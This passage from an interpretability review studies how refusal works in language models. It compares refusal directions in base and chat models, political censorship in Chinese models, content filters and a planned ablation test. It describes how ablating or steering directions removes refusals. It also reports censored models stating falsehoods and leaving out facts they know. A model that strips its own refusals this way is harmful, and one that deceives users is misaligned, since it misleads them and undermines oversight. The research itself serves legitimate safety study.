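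That is small but not zero. Two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of 0.012, and random directions that match the way OLMo's activity varies stay below 0.070 in 95 percent of cases. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agree almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low value. Across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final form, but its cosine to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so pretraining was not slowly approaching the chat model's direction.

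The moral subspace, which consists of all combinations of three directions for moral content, developed very differently. Its cosine to its final pretrained form was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and was 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The first stage of chat training, which used example conversations, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and the later stages did not rotate it further.

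Reblitz-Richardson compares the 0.999 with the 0.155, but the first figure is between two stages of pretraining. The figure for the moral subspace before and after chat training is 0.757, which is still far above 0.155. However, the moral directions come from the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a template marker whose role the model learns mainly in chat training. Chat training may therefore change activity at that marker a great deal whatever the topic. A better comparison would trace the judgment direction, which also comes from the decision token, back into the base model.

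Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested what directions from a base model do in chat models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with two chat models made from it: Meta's Instruct version and a version other researchers had trained on the public Tulu 3 dataset. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Origin of the direction | Harmful requests, direction ablated | Harmless requests, direction added |
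|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 17 | 59 |
| Tulu version | Tulu version | 79 | 100 |
| Tulu version | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | Tulu version | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |

Without intervention, the base model refused 21 percent of the harmful requests and the two chat models refused nearly all of them. The refusal direction from the base model had almost no effect in Instruct, but a direction for true and false statements worked about equally well whether it came from the base model or from Instruct. Chat training therefore doesn't disrupt every direction, which supports the idea that it changed refusal more than other concepts.

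But the base direction did work in the Tulu version, making it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. The Tulu direction also had a large effect in Instruct, although the two models learned to refuse in separate training runs. Both may have drawn on something in the base model, or similar training data may have led them to similar solutions. The training method also affects the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that each of three training objectives moved it away from the base model's direction and from the directions the other two produced.

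### Features that only the chat model has

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It gives each feature j a single activation for a given text, shared by both models, and two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activity and one for the chat model's. If the base direction has shrunk to almost nothing, the feature is useful only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with

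Δ(j) = ½ × (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|))

A feature scores 0.5 if its directions in the base and chat models are equally long, and 1 if it has no direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues count features that score above 0.9 as chat-only.

Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The usual training method produced 3,176 chat-only features, but most were errors, because the method penalises long directions and can shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. A method that instead limits how many features can be active produced 134 chat-only features and 62,373 shared ones. Chat training therefore created few, if any, new concepts in that layer.

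Five of the chat-only features that the paper describes concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on an insulting remark about French people. Another is active on stereotypes, including that remark, but not on the bomb request. A third responds to sensitive content in general, and a fourth to harmful content in the user's message. The fifth becomes active after the model has refused, so it is probably a result of refusals. None is clearly about rules or permission. Adding the harmful-instructions feature at its highest recorded activation made Gemma cite safety precautions and say that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, though it then gave some instructions. This test used one prompt, so it shows only that the feature can produce refusal-like replies.

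About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on template markers. Minder and colleagues tested how much the markers matter by running the chat model's upper layers on the base model's middle-layer activity, substituting the chat model's activity only at the markers. For the first words of the reply, this brought predictions about as close to the chat model's usual ones as adding the most chat-specific features at every token. Much of what chat training changed therefore seems to occur at the markers, where refusal directions are also easiest to find.

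The crosscoder can't show whether these features are new. Suppose a base model has a feature for danger that is active on news reports, and chat training makes the same direction active on requests for dangerous instructions. The base model doesn't use the direction on those requests, so a crosscoder feature that is active only there will have no base direction and will count as chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new features from old ones that have become active on different inputs. Some of their chat-only features could therefore be old features that drifted.

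### Neurons in base and chat models

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) compared individual neurons in eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. In each model, they found the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between harmful and benign prompts. Setting those neurons to zero reduced refusals in the chat models by 36 to 98 percent. In the base models, changing the corresponding neurons mostly changed the content of the text. Nous Research, where all three researchers work, concludes in its summary *Model Neuroscience* that the structure exists in the base model and that alignment training connects it to a "behavioral gate".

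The evidence that chat models inherit a structure for refusal from base models is weak. In both, the selected neurons lie mostly in the last layers, but this pattern is not specific to harm. In the smallest Llama chat model, 87 percent of the top 200 neurons for refusal are in the last three layers, compared with 86.5 percent for a task about capital cities and 82.5 percent for one about grammatical agreement. The neurons themselves mostly differ between base and chat models. The base and chat versions of that Llama model share only 17 of their top 200 neurons for refusal, and a Qwen pair shares 28 of 200.

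Low overlap isn't good evidence for a new mechanism either. For capital cities, the two versions of the Llama model share 29 of 200 neurons, although the base model had surely learned the capitals already. Du and colleagues also found that chat training barely changed where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts. The set of neurons with the largest differences can evidently change while the knowledge stays.

Most of the base models also refused only 2 to 20 percent of the harmful prompts to begin with, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. Qwen2.5 72B, which refused the most, went from 35.4 to 21.2 percent when Herring and colleagues set its selected neurons to zero. That drop is hard to reconcile with their claim that base models show no behavioural effect. Some of the chat results are uncertain too. Before any neuron was changed, Llama 3.2 1B refused 43.4 percent of the prompts in one experiment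 and 90 percent in another. Herring and colleagues attribute such gaps to the number of prompts they used to choose the neurons, but that choice can't affect an unmodified model.

One example shows that strengthening a refusal can easily introduce the language of prohibition. The small Llama chat model's response to a question about how to pick a lock was normally a refusal without a reason. Doubling the selected neurons' activation changed the response to a statement that it could not provide information on illegal activities. With the same question and the same doubling, a base model's response did not mention the law and began to explain how to pick a padlock.

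### How old concepts could feed a new decision

The two accounts conflict only if refusal has to be entirely old or entirely new. Chat training could build a new signal at the decision token and connect old concepts to it. Suppose a base model has a harm feature and a prohibition feature. Chat training adds a refusal signal along a new direction, at right angles to both, with strength

refusal = 1.0 × harm + 0.3 × prohibition

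and the model refuses when the signal is at least 0.9. On a request that activates both features at strength 1, the signal is 1.3. Without the prohibition feature it is 1.0 and the model still refuses, and without the harm feature it is 0.3 and the model answers. The refusal direction has a cosine of zero with everything in the base model, yet refusal depends almost entirely on a concept the base model already had.

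The main thing chat training adds may be a connection between recognising a harmful request and declining it. This would fit most of the results. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction is mostly new, but patching experiments suggest that it draws on the model's representation of harm. In Gemma and Qwen, the base model could already turn the chat model's refusal direction into a refusal, so the wording of refusals may also predate chat training. But base models already connect harm to refusal some of the time, and the results from Llama and LLaMA 1 suggest that chat training can either strengthen that connection or replace it.

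Chat training may have left a prohibition feature from pretraining unconnected to refusal, or connected it to refusal without changing when it is active. In both cases the feature's activity would look the same before and after chat training, so a crosscoder would class it as shared. A search limited to chat-only features would miss it, and Minder and colleagues left their shared features largely unexplored. Chat training could also have caused feature drift, so that the prohibition feature began to respond to requests that the model should decline, even if they contain no words about rules.

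Researchers could distinguish feature drift from the other two cases by comparing the feature's activity in the base and chat models on identical prompts. To find a new connection, they would have to ablate the feature in both models and check whether refusals fall only in the chat model. None of these studies did this for a prohibition feature. The connection might also be too weak to change the reply, as in the example above.

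## Censored topics and filters outside the model

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Many models from Chinese developers avoid answering questions about those events, even though the questions ask for history and answering them wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. These models are the closest thing researchers have to a natural test of how a model handles topics that are prohibited but not harmful.

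A service can also withhold a reply that the chat model was willing to give, because a separate filter blocked it.

### Refusals, denials and falsehoods

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies five Chinese models that withhold political information without having been trained to do so for the experiment. The researchers generated 960 questions on twelve topics, including Tiananmen, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, using 90 of them in the main test. They compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics.

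| Model | Replies that refused | Replies that contradicted a fact | Facts mentioned in an average reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4 | 36.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.6 | 45.4 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.1 | 37.6 | 14.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6 | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0 | 43.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 |

All five models stated falsehoods more often than they refused. Some falsehoods were flat denials. For example, when asked what restrictions on Tibetan Buddhism human rights groups had reported, Qwen3-VL-8B replied that the government had always protected religious freedom. About 46 percent of DeepSeek's replies neither refused nor contradicted a fact, but its average reply mentioned so few facts that many of those replies must have left out most of the answer.

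These figures aren't general rates. The selection procedure scored a falsehood as 0 and a refusal as 50, so it favoured questions that produce falsehoods over questions that models always refuse.

The models usually leave out some of the facts they have learned. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on honest answers unrelated to the censored topics, and the share of facts it gave correctly over ten replies rose from 26 to 73 percent. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

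The cause of this behavior is less certain. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that refusals by Chinese-developed models are sensitive to China's domestic political context, but cautions that its comparison can't show that Chinese regulation caused this. Chinese and American models showed no statistically significant difference in how specifically their refusals target politics.

### Protest features and the date in June

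Casademunt and colleagues also used an SAE to look for withheld knowledge. The SAE had about 65,000 features and came from the middle layer of the model. Its training text was 90 percent web pages and 10 percent chatbot conversations. They read the features at the start of the reply, where they had inserted an opening phrase that restated the question. They then ranked each feature f by

score(f) = (average activation here − usual activation) × log(1 / share of tokens on which f is active)

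The second factor gives rare features higher scores. If two features are both 2 units above their usual activation, one active on a thousandth of all tokens scores 2 × 6.9 = 13.8, and one active on a tenth scores 2 × 2.3 = 4.6.

Two features related to protests were active on a question about common symbols used to remember June 4, 1989. The question doesn't mention a protest, so the model seems to have made the connection from the date. A feature for distributing leaflets was active on a question about how Falun Gong practitioners organise protests abroad. Most of the other features just reflected the words in the text, and the researchers did not find SAEs effective for uncovering withheld knowledge.

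The protest features seem to represent the topic itself rather than its restriction. Any model that has learned the history should associate the date with protests, including one that discusses them freely. The researchers based the features' descriptions on ordinary text after removing passages that mentioned the sensitive Chinese topics, so these features evidently respond to protests elsewhere too.

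The same precaution would have made a feature for restricted topics hard to recognise, because such a feature might be most active on the passages about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Falun Gong that the researchers removed before describing the features. The inserted opening also committed the model to an answer, so any feature for declining might have been weaker than usual. The researchers read the features but didn't steer or ablate them, so the experiment can't show whether the protest features contribute to refusals or falsehoods.

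### The same topic, a different reply

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a case in which recognising a topic was not enough to make a model refuse. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. In Chinese, it refused the prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. According to the paper, the model's activity distinguished the topics equally well in both languages.

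Four models also responded to identical Chinese prompts with four different strategies. The paper concludes that models easily detect political topics, and that each developer's training determines what the model does next. It contrasts Microsoft's Phi-4, whose refusals depended on how provocative the prompt was, with Chinese models, which refused to discuss Tiananmen however the question was framed.

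Interventions show that the political signal can affect the reply. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that ablating a political-sensitivity direction changed the output in three of the four models in a companion study, though a direction from one model did not work in another. In another test, steering along the difference in means between sensitive and control prompts reduced refusals of Tiananmen prompts from 100 percent to zero. Tiananmen, which had eight prompts, was the only one of 15 political categories that the model consistently refused, and the overall refusal rate was 7.5 percent. The paper's check found that the automatic count missed some refusals and couldn't confirm the effect of each steering strength.

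Even if ablating a direction stops the refusal, this doesn't show that the direction represents restriction. Sensitive prompts differ from controls in topic as well as in being restricted, and removing the topic alone could stop the refusal. For example, a model could stop refusing a question about Tiananmen because the ablation removed the information that the question is about Tiananmen.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models with different designs, describes a feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Communist Party's positions. The paper reports that steering this feature had a strong and specific effect on that alignment. Agreeing with official positions is a broader behaviour than refusing, so this isn't clearly a prohibition feature either.

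The same paper describes a closer candidate, unrelated to politics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a feature that controls whether it refuses requests for copyrighted material. When the researchers steered the feature negatively, the model tried to write text it would otherwise have refused to produce. Most of that text was invented, so the feature controls refusal, not access to the protected text. Steering it positively made the model treat harmless questions as requests for copyrighted work.

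Copyright is a legal restriction, and requests for song lyrics are hardly dangerous, so the steering results are some of the best evidence that a feature tied to a restriction can control refusals. They don't show whether the feature represents copyright, a rule about copyright or just the act of declining on copyright grounds.

### Skipping the reasoning

Political refusals can also differ from refusals of harmful requests in the reasoning that comes before the reply. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three Qwen models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. These models sometimes end the reasoning section without writing anything in it, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression. They counted how often this happened on 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless prompts and 1,455 prompts that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to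 find objectionable.

| Model size | Harmful prompts refused | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts, reasoning skipped | Political prompts, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| 32 billion | 25.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

The largest model gave 95 percent of its political refusals without reasoning, compared with about 10 percent of its refusals of harmful prompts. If one process produced both kinds of refusal, the proportions should have been more alike. The models also skipped reasoning on many political prompts that they did not refuse. In the largest model, these made up a third of all political prompts. Many of the replies to them repeated official positions, often on Chinese sovereignty.

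Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to reason. To find the topics it refuses, they had it list sensitive subjects, tested each with six requests, and used the refused subjects to prompt further lists. It refused questions about Tibet, protests and the Chinese political system, all of which Llama 3.3 answered. The two models agreed much more closely on illegal activities. In a balanced set of 300 replies from the DeepSeek model, it skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the replies without reasoning were refusals.

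Rager and colleagues tested whether the missing reasoning causes refusal by forcing the model to skip it on 100 harmless requests. The model refused only three. Skipping the reasoning is therefore not enough to cause refusal, though it could still matter on political questions.

They also report a smaller effect on the first word of the reply. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it is turned into a probability. They computed

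S = (logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay", reasoning skipped) / (the same difference, reasoning complete)

S averaged 3.43, and Rager and colleagues take any value above 1 to mean that skipping makes refusal more likely. That holds only if the difference starts out positive. If the difference went from −1 to −3.43, S would also be 3.43, but "Sorry" would have become less likely. A negative difference is quite possible on harmless requests, so the three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret than the ratio.

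Another of their results suggests that retraining can hide a restriction without removing it. The company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship. At full numerical precision, the new model refused none of ten groups of topics, but a version with weights rounded to lower precision refused all ten. Rounding the weights can't easily create a detailed set of political refusals, so much of the old connection between these topics and refusal was probably still there.

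### Whether refusal and evasion share a direction

Cyberey and Evans looked for two directions, one for refusal and one for thought suppression. For refusal, they sampled possible openings s of the reply to each prompt x and computed

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) × f(s)

where p is the opening's probability and f is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 for an unclear opening. If 70 percent of the probability is on refusals, 20 percent on compliance and 10 percent on unclear openings, the score is 0.5. They used these scores to weight the activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and subtracted the result for compliance from the result for refusal. Steering along this direction raised and lowered refusals in eight chat models.

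They found the thought-suppression direction in the same way, but scored each prompt by the probability that the model would skip its reasoning minus the probability that it would start reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, political prompts had the highest average projection onto this direction, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Subtracting the direction made reasoning more likely, and in the published examples the model then discussed events it had previously refused to discuss. In one, it listed political suppression and government censorship among the reasons why Tiananmen is taboo. The model therefore has information about the restriction, although this could be ordinary knowledge about China and may not have caused the refusal.

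The paper's main text gives no cosine similarity between the two directions, so it doesn't show whether they are separate. The steering examples don't show this either. With stronger steering, the model went from defending the One-China principle to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. This changed its position on a contested question, so the steering may have affected more than the decision to withhold information.

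Casademunt and colleagues tested this more directly, using public versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. If that direction caused both the refusals and the falsehoods, removing it should have nearly eliminated them.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | False replies before | False replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 23.4% |
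| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.6% | 0.6% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

Refusals almost disappeared, but the models still gave false replies. These became more common in the smaller model, perhaps because it now answered falsely where it had previously refused. They fell by about a third in the larger model, so refusal and falsehood may partly overlap in that model. But the drop may also come from the light retraining that the altered models received to repair damage, since Casademunt and colleagues found that even training on ordinary conversations can make replies more truthful. Refusal and falsehood on these topics therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

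The models' activity carries some information about whether a reply is false or deceptive, which is different from information that the topic is forbidden. Casademunt and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. When they applied the probes to the political replies, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on true and on false replies) was 71 percent in Qwen3-32B and 83 percent in the smaller model. The probe for Qwen3-32B also flagged 43 percent of the truthful replies.

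### When another program blocks the reply

A content filter is a separate classifier, often itself a language model. It can screen a request before the chat model receives it, or a reply before the user sees it. If its score for forbidden content passes a threshold, the service sends a stock message such as "I can't help with that". Mallagundla and Patel (2026) describe several designs in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma classify a request or a finished reply, while newer filters label each word as the chat model writes it and can stop the reply partway.

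If a filter blocks the request, the chat model may never have processed it, in which case there is no activity to examine. The chat model has already written some text, possibly a complete answer, if a filter blocks the reply. The stock message does not show what the chat model's features were doing in either case.

Suppose users send a service 100 requests. A filter blocks 30, the chat model refuses 20 of the remaining 70, and a second filter blocks 10 of the 50 answers. Users see 60 refusals, but the chat model produced only 20. Ablating a feature responsible for all 20 would leave the other 40 unchanged, and the second filter might block some of the new answers.

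Filters outside the model also affect research on political censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that refusals specific to Chinese politics were concentrated in Chinese models tested through their developers' online services. Filters could account for some of that pattern. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers, as Cyberey and Evans did, can rule them out.

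### Features that serve as a filter

Some filters use the chat model's own internal activity. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, is one example. According to Mallagundla and Patel, it runs a probe that needs little compute on the model's activity as a first check, before a larger classifier. The model's activity therefore helps determine whether the user gets an answer, but a program outside the model still does the blocking.

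Mallagundla and Patel built a similar monitor for topics. A telephone company might want its billing assistant to avoid legal advice, for example. They trained small detectors on SAE features from the last ten layers of two Gemma 3 models to label each token with one of seven business topics, including legal, financial and healthcare. They did not change the models or the SAEs.

The detectors were trained on finished conversations that Gemma only read, then used on replies that Gemma was writing. This works because Gemma's activity at a token never depends on later tokens, so it is computed the same way in both cases. One method selected the 150 features per layer whose average activation differed most between topics, relative to the variation within a topic. Detectors using these features scored 95.0 to 96.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed tokens and false alarms. On Gemma's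 own replies, they assigned 90 to 97 percent of tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

Gemma wrote about legal or medical matters without declining, while detectors that used the features labelled the text. Nobody steered or ablated the features, so the results don't show whether Gemma uses them. Detectors trained on the raw activations were about as accurate, so the SAE mainly made the detectors smaller and their inputs easier to inspect.

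The features also seem to track the current topic of the text more than the user's request. When Mallagundla and Patel deleted one requested topic from a reply but left it in the request, the detectors assigned an average of only 1 to 4 percent of the reply to that topic. A prohibition detector that worked like this would flag a summary of a school's phone ban, even though the request is harmless.

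A filter of this kind can also make the results of an ablation experiment misleading. For example, a service might block any reply in which a prohibition feature is strongly active. If a researcher ablates that feature before the filter checks it, the blocked replies will start to reach the user, and the feature will appear to have caused the model's refusals. But the model may have been writing the same answers before the ablation. To check this, the researcher would have to switch off the filter and compare what the model writes with and without the feature.

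## How to test whether a prohibition feature causes refusals

Feature 110577 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Neuronpedia labels "prohibition", is convenient to test because the model and its SAE are both public. No published experiment seems to have switched this feature on or off, so the design below doesn't build on an earlier one.

The test measures the probability of refusal using only harmless requests, including some that the model refuses by mistake. Because the requests are harmless, the experiment doesn't produce harmful text even if switching off the feature makes refusals rarer. The researcher also runs the model without a content filter.

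The Neuronpedia entry for feature 110577 shows no example texts, so it gives no typical or maximum activation. The researcher has to find the feature's natural range by running the SAE on a large sample of documents and conversations. The feature's listed frequency is one token in 12,500, so it would probably be active on at most one or two tokens across 400 ordinary requests of 20 tokens each. A feature that is inactive during a refusal can't have caused it, so this one could explain few refusals except those of requests that mention or suggest a ban. The test therefore needs requests of that kind.

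### A withdrawn probe result

A correlation found inside a model can be an artefact. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an example from their own work in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They disguised requests by replacing some Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and announcing the encoding. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 percent of the harmful requests and 99 percent of the harmless ones. To test whether models still represented harm in such requests, they fitted a harm direction to activity on normally spelled requests and applied it to the disguised versions. This direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models they tested.

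However, the researchers had fitted the direction to the same requests in their normal spelling. When a model can read a disguised request, its activity is close to its activity on the original, so the probe could succeed by matching individual requests. On requests left out of the fit, its scores fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the length of a request scored 0.654, because the harmful requests were longer on average. Shuffling the labels, a standard check, did not reveal the problem. The researchers withdrew the result.

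Zhang, Xu and colleagues also note that they ran no intervention, so even a valid probe could not have shown whether refusal depends on the harm signal. A test of feature 110577 needs interventions. All versions of a prompt should go in the same set, either the one used to choose the settings or the one used for the final test.

### Measuring refusal

For each prompt, the researcher can sample ten replies, as Zhang and colleagues did in their work on single words, and have another language model label them. The labels need to separate refusals from other ways of not answering. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) used six categories, including explicit refusal, claimed inability and uncertainty. They didn't tell the labelling model which replies came from an edited run. When they rescored the same replies from one steering experiment with an older phrase-matching rule,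 the share counted as declining to answer rose from 79.0 to 92.3 percent.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a larger disagreement between phrase-matching and a language model judge for Gemma 2 9B. Ablating 250 SAE features cut refusals of prompts about the model itself from 100 to 35 percent as measured by phrase-matching. As measured by the judge, formal refusals fell only from 65 to 40 percent, and most of the lost refusals became vaguer deflections, so the ablation had mainly changed the wording. Ablating feature 110577, which promotes words such as "prohibited", could easily have the same effect.

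Yeo and colleagues measured the probability that the reply begins with "I". This is faster than testing complete replies because the model doesn't have to generate them. It is useful for trying out settings, but the final test should use complete replies.

The researcher should also run the unedited model twice to see how many refusal verdicts change without any intervention. Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned off random sampling and still found that a repeat run reproduced only 12 to 58 percent of the replies exactly. Processing prompts in different batches changes the rounding, which can change a word and then everything after it. Between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts also changed, which would be 4 to 17 verdicts on 400 prompts.

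Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recommends writing down the hypotheses and the criteria for success or failure before collecting data. This matters here because a researcher who tried enough doses and layers would eventually find a setting that seemed to work.

### Step 1: vary the prohibition and the refusal separately

The prompts should differ in whether they mention a prohibition and in whether Llama tends to refuse them. Varying these two factors separately gives four cells:

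| | Llama tends to answer | Llama tends to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a prohibition | "Phones are prohibited in our theatre. How can an actor fake a sneeze in the last scene?" | "Phones are prohibited in our theatre. How can an actor fake a stabbing in the last scene?" |
| Mentions no prohibition | "Phones are permitted in our theatre. How can an actor fake a sneeze in the last scene?" | "Phones are permitted in our theatre. How can an actor fake a stabbing in the last scene?" |

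The rule about phones is unrelated to the question. Replacing "prohibited" with "permitted" is better than deleting the sentence because the prompt stays the same length and still mentions a rule. A third version with "available" would show whether "permitted" itself reduces refusals.

Llama may well answer the question about a stabbing, so the researcher has to sort the prompts by how the model responds. In the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 10 of 100 harmless requests with the same themes as harmful ones. Finding a few hundred suitable prompts could mean screening several thousand, but the OR-Bench collection has about 80,000. Prompts that Llama refuses in two to eight of ten replies are the most useful, because refusals can then either rise or fall. The baseline needs fresh replies because some prompts will have passed the screen through an unusually high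 number of refusals, and their refusal rate would probably fall in the next run even without any intervention.

The possible links between the feature and refusal predict different results:

| Link | Where the feature is active | What Llama refuses more often |
|---|---|---|
| Feature causes refusal | On "prohibited" | The "prohibited" versions, mainly of requests it already tends to refuse |
| Harm causes both | On "prohibited", and also from "stabbing" onwards | Requests like the stabbing one, in either version |
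| Feature follows from refusal | On "prohibited", and also just before a refusal | Requests like the stabbing one, in either version |
| Unrelated | On "prohibited" | Requests like the stabbing one, in either version |

The feature's activity at each word doesn't depend on later words, so it is the same throughout the first sentence whether the question is about a sneeze or a stabbing, and can differ only later in the prompt. If the activity first differs at "stabbing", the feature probably responds to harm as well as to prohibition. If it differs only at the template's closing markers, the feature may be responding to a refusal signal from an earlier layer.

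If Llama refuses the "prohibited" versions more often, the word affects refusal, but possibly through another feature. Llama may also be treating the rule as applying to the request. If Llama refuses both versions equally often, the feature probably has little effect on these requests, or something else offsets its effect.

### Step 2: compare the feature with the refusal direction

The researcher computes the refusal direction r at layer 11 and its cosine similarity to d, the direction that feature 110577 contributes. Yeo and colleagues found that layer 11 gave the best refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and the feature also comes from a layer numbered 11. However, layer numbering varies between publications, so the researcher should check that both vectors come from the same place in the model. For example, Che and Li describe a place in Gemma that one source calls the input to layer 15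 and another calls the output of layer 14.

The usual way to find the refusal direction r requires harmful requests, but the model doesn't have to write a reply, because the researcher only reads the activity before the first word. The researcher should also build a second direction from harmless requests that Llama refused and harmless requests that it answered. This direction is closer to what the test measures, and in earlier work the two kinds of direction were nearly at right angles.

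A small cosine similarity can still exceed what chance would produce. Llama's activity has 4,096 numbers per token, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The best match among 131,072 random directions, the number of features in the SAE, would have a cosine of about 0.07. A cosine of 0.05 would be notable for a feature chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it had the highest cosine in the SAE. Real activity doesn't vary equally in all directions, so the feature's rank among all the SAE's features is a better guide than these figures.

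The work on concept cones found that directions orthogonal to r can also affect refusal, so a feature with low cosine similarity to r is still worth testing.

### Step 3: switch the feature off

To test necessity, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution at every token of the request:

h′ = h − f(h) d

where f(h) is the feature's activation. This leaves the rest of the activity as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to capture. Prakash and colleagues instead set features to zero inside the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. With their method, the baseline should be a run on the full reconstruction, or else any damage from imperfect reconstruction will look like an effect of the feature.

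Che and Li recommend a milder edit that uses only values the feature takes on real prompts. They swap the feature's values between matched prompts. Let R(x, z) be the probability of refusal on prompt version x when the feature has value z, with P for the "prohibited" version and N for the "permitted" one. Then

contrast = R(P, z_P) − R(N, z_N)

removal = (R(P, z_P) − R(P, z_N)) / contrast

installation = (R(N, z_P) − R(N, z_N)) / contrast

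The test uses two prompts that differ only in whether they say "prohibited" or "permitted", and swaps the feature's value between them. Removal is the share of the word's effect on refusals that disappears when the "prohibited" prompt gets the lower value from the "permitted" one. Installation is the share that appears when the "permitted" prompt gets the higher value instead. Removal tests whether the feature is necessary for the effect, and installation tests whether it is sufficient.

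Suppose, using invented numbers, that Llama refuses the "prohibited" versions with probability 0.50 and the "permitted" ones with probability 0.40, so the contrast is 0.10. Giving the "prohibited" versions the feature values from their matching "permitted" versions lowers the refusal probability to 0.47, so removal is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. Doing the reverse raises the refusal probability of the "permitted" versions from 0.40 to 0.41, so installation is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. These fractions mean little unless the contrast is reliably above zero, and Che and Li compute them only when it is.

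The reported fractions for installation and removal vary widely. In a small base model, a set of 147 features for making verbs agree with their subjects scored about 0.95 on both. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for unfamiliar names scored 0.12 for installation and 0.07 for removal, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Yet strong steering with the same feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent.

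A feature may contribute to refusals even if removing it has little effect. Che and Li also tested a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction's projection to zero at one layer and one token reduced refusals by 5 points, while ablating the direction at every layer and token reduced them by 45. If removing a whole refusal direction at one place has so little effect, editing a single feature in one layer could easily have even less.

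### Step 4: add the feature in graded doses

To test whether the feature is sufficient to cause refusals, the researcher takes prompts that don't mention a prohibition and raises the feature's activation to several values, such as its median when active, its 95th percentile, its natural maximum and three times that maximum.

Adding one unit of the direction d does not necessarily raise the feature's activation by one, because the SAE detects the feature with a different direction, e. The gain is g = e·d. To move the feature's score from z to a target z*, where z is the score before the SAE applies its threshold, the edit is

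h′ = h + ((z* − z) / g) d

Che and Li measured a gain of about 0.28 for the unfamiliar-names feature. With that gain, raising the score from 2 to 9 requires adding 7/0.28 = 25 units of d. The researcher should then run the SAE again to check that the feature has reached its target.

If the feature contributes to ordinary refusals, setting it higher should increase refusals, and the increase should begin within the range of values the feature takes naturally. The unfamiliar-names feature failed this test. Setting it near its 95th percentile raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 points (95 percent interval −1.2 to 4.2), and setting it to nearly four times its largest natural value raised the share by 12 points. Setting the refusal direction to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points, so this kind of test can detect an effect at natural strength.

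The main test should add the feature at the words of the request, with a separate comparison that adds it at the last tokens before the reply. When Zhang and colleagues added their harm-word direction at the last two tokens, almost all the effect came from the final one. A prohibition feature added there might only make "I" more likely as the first word of the reply.

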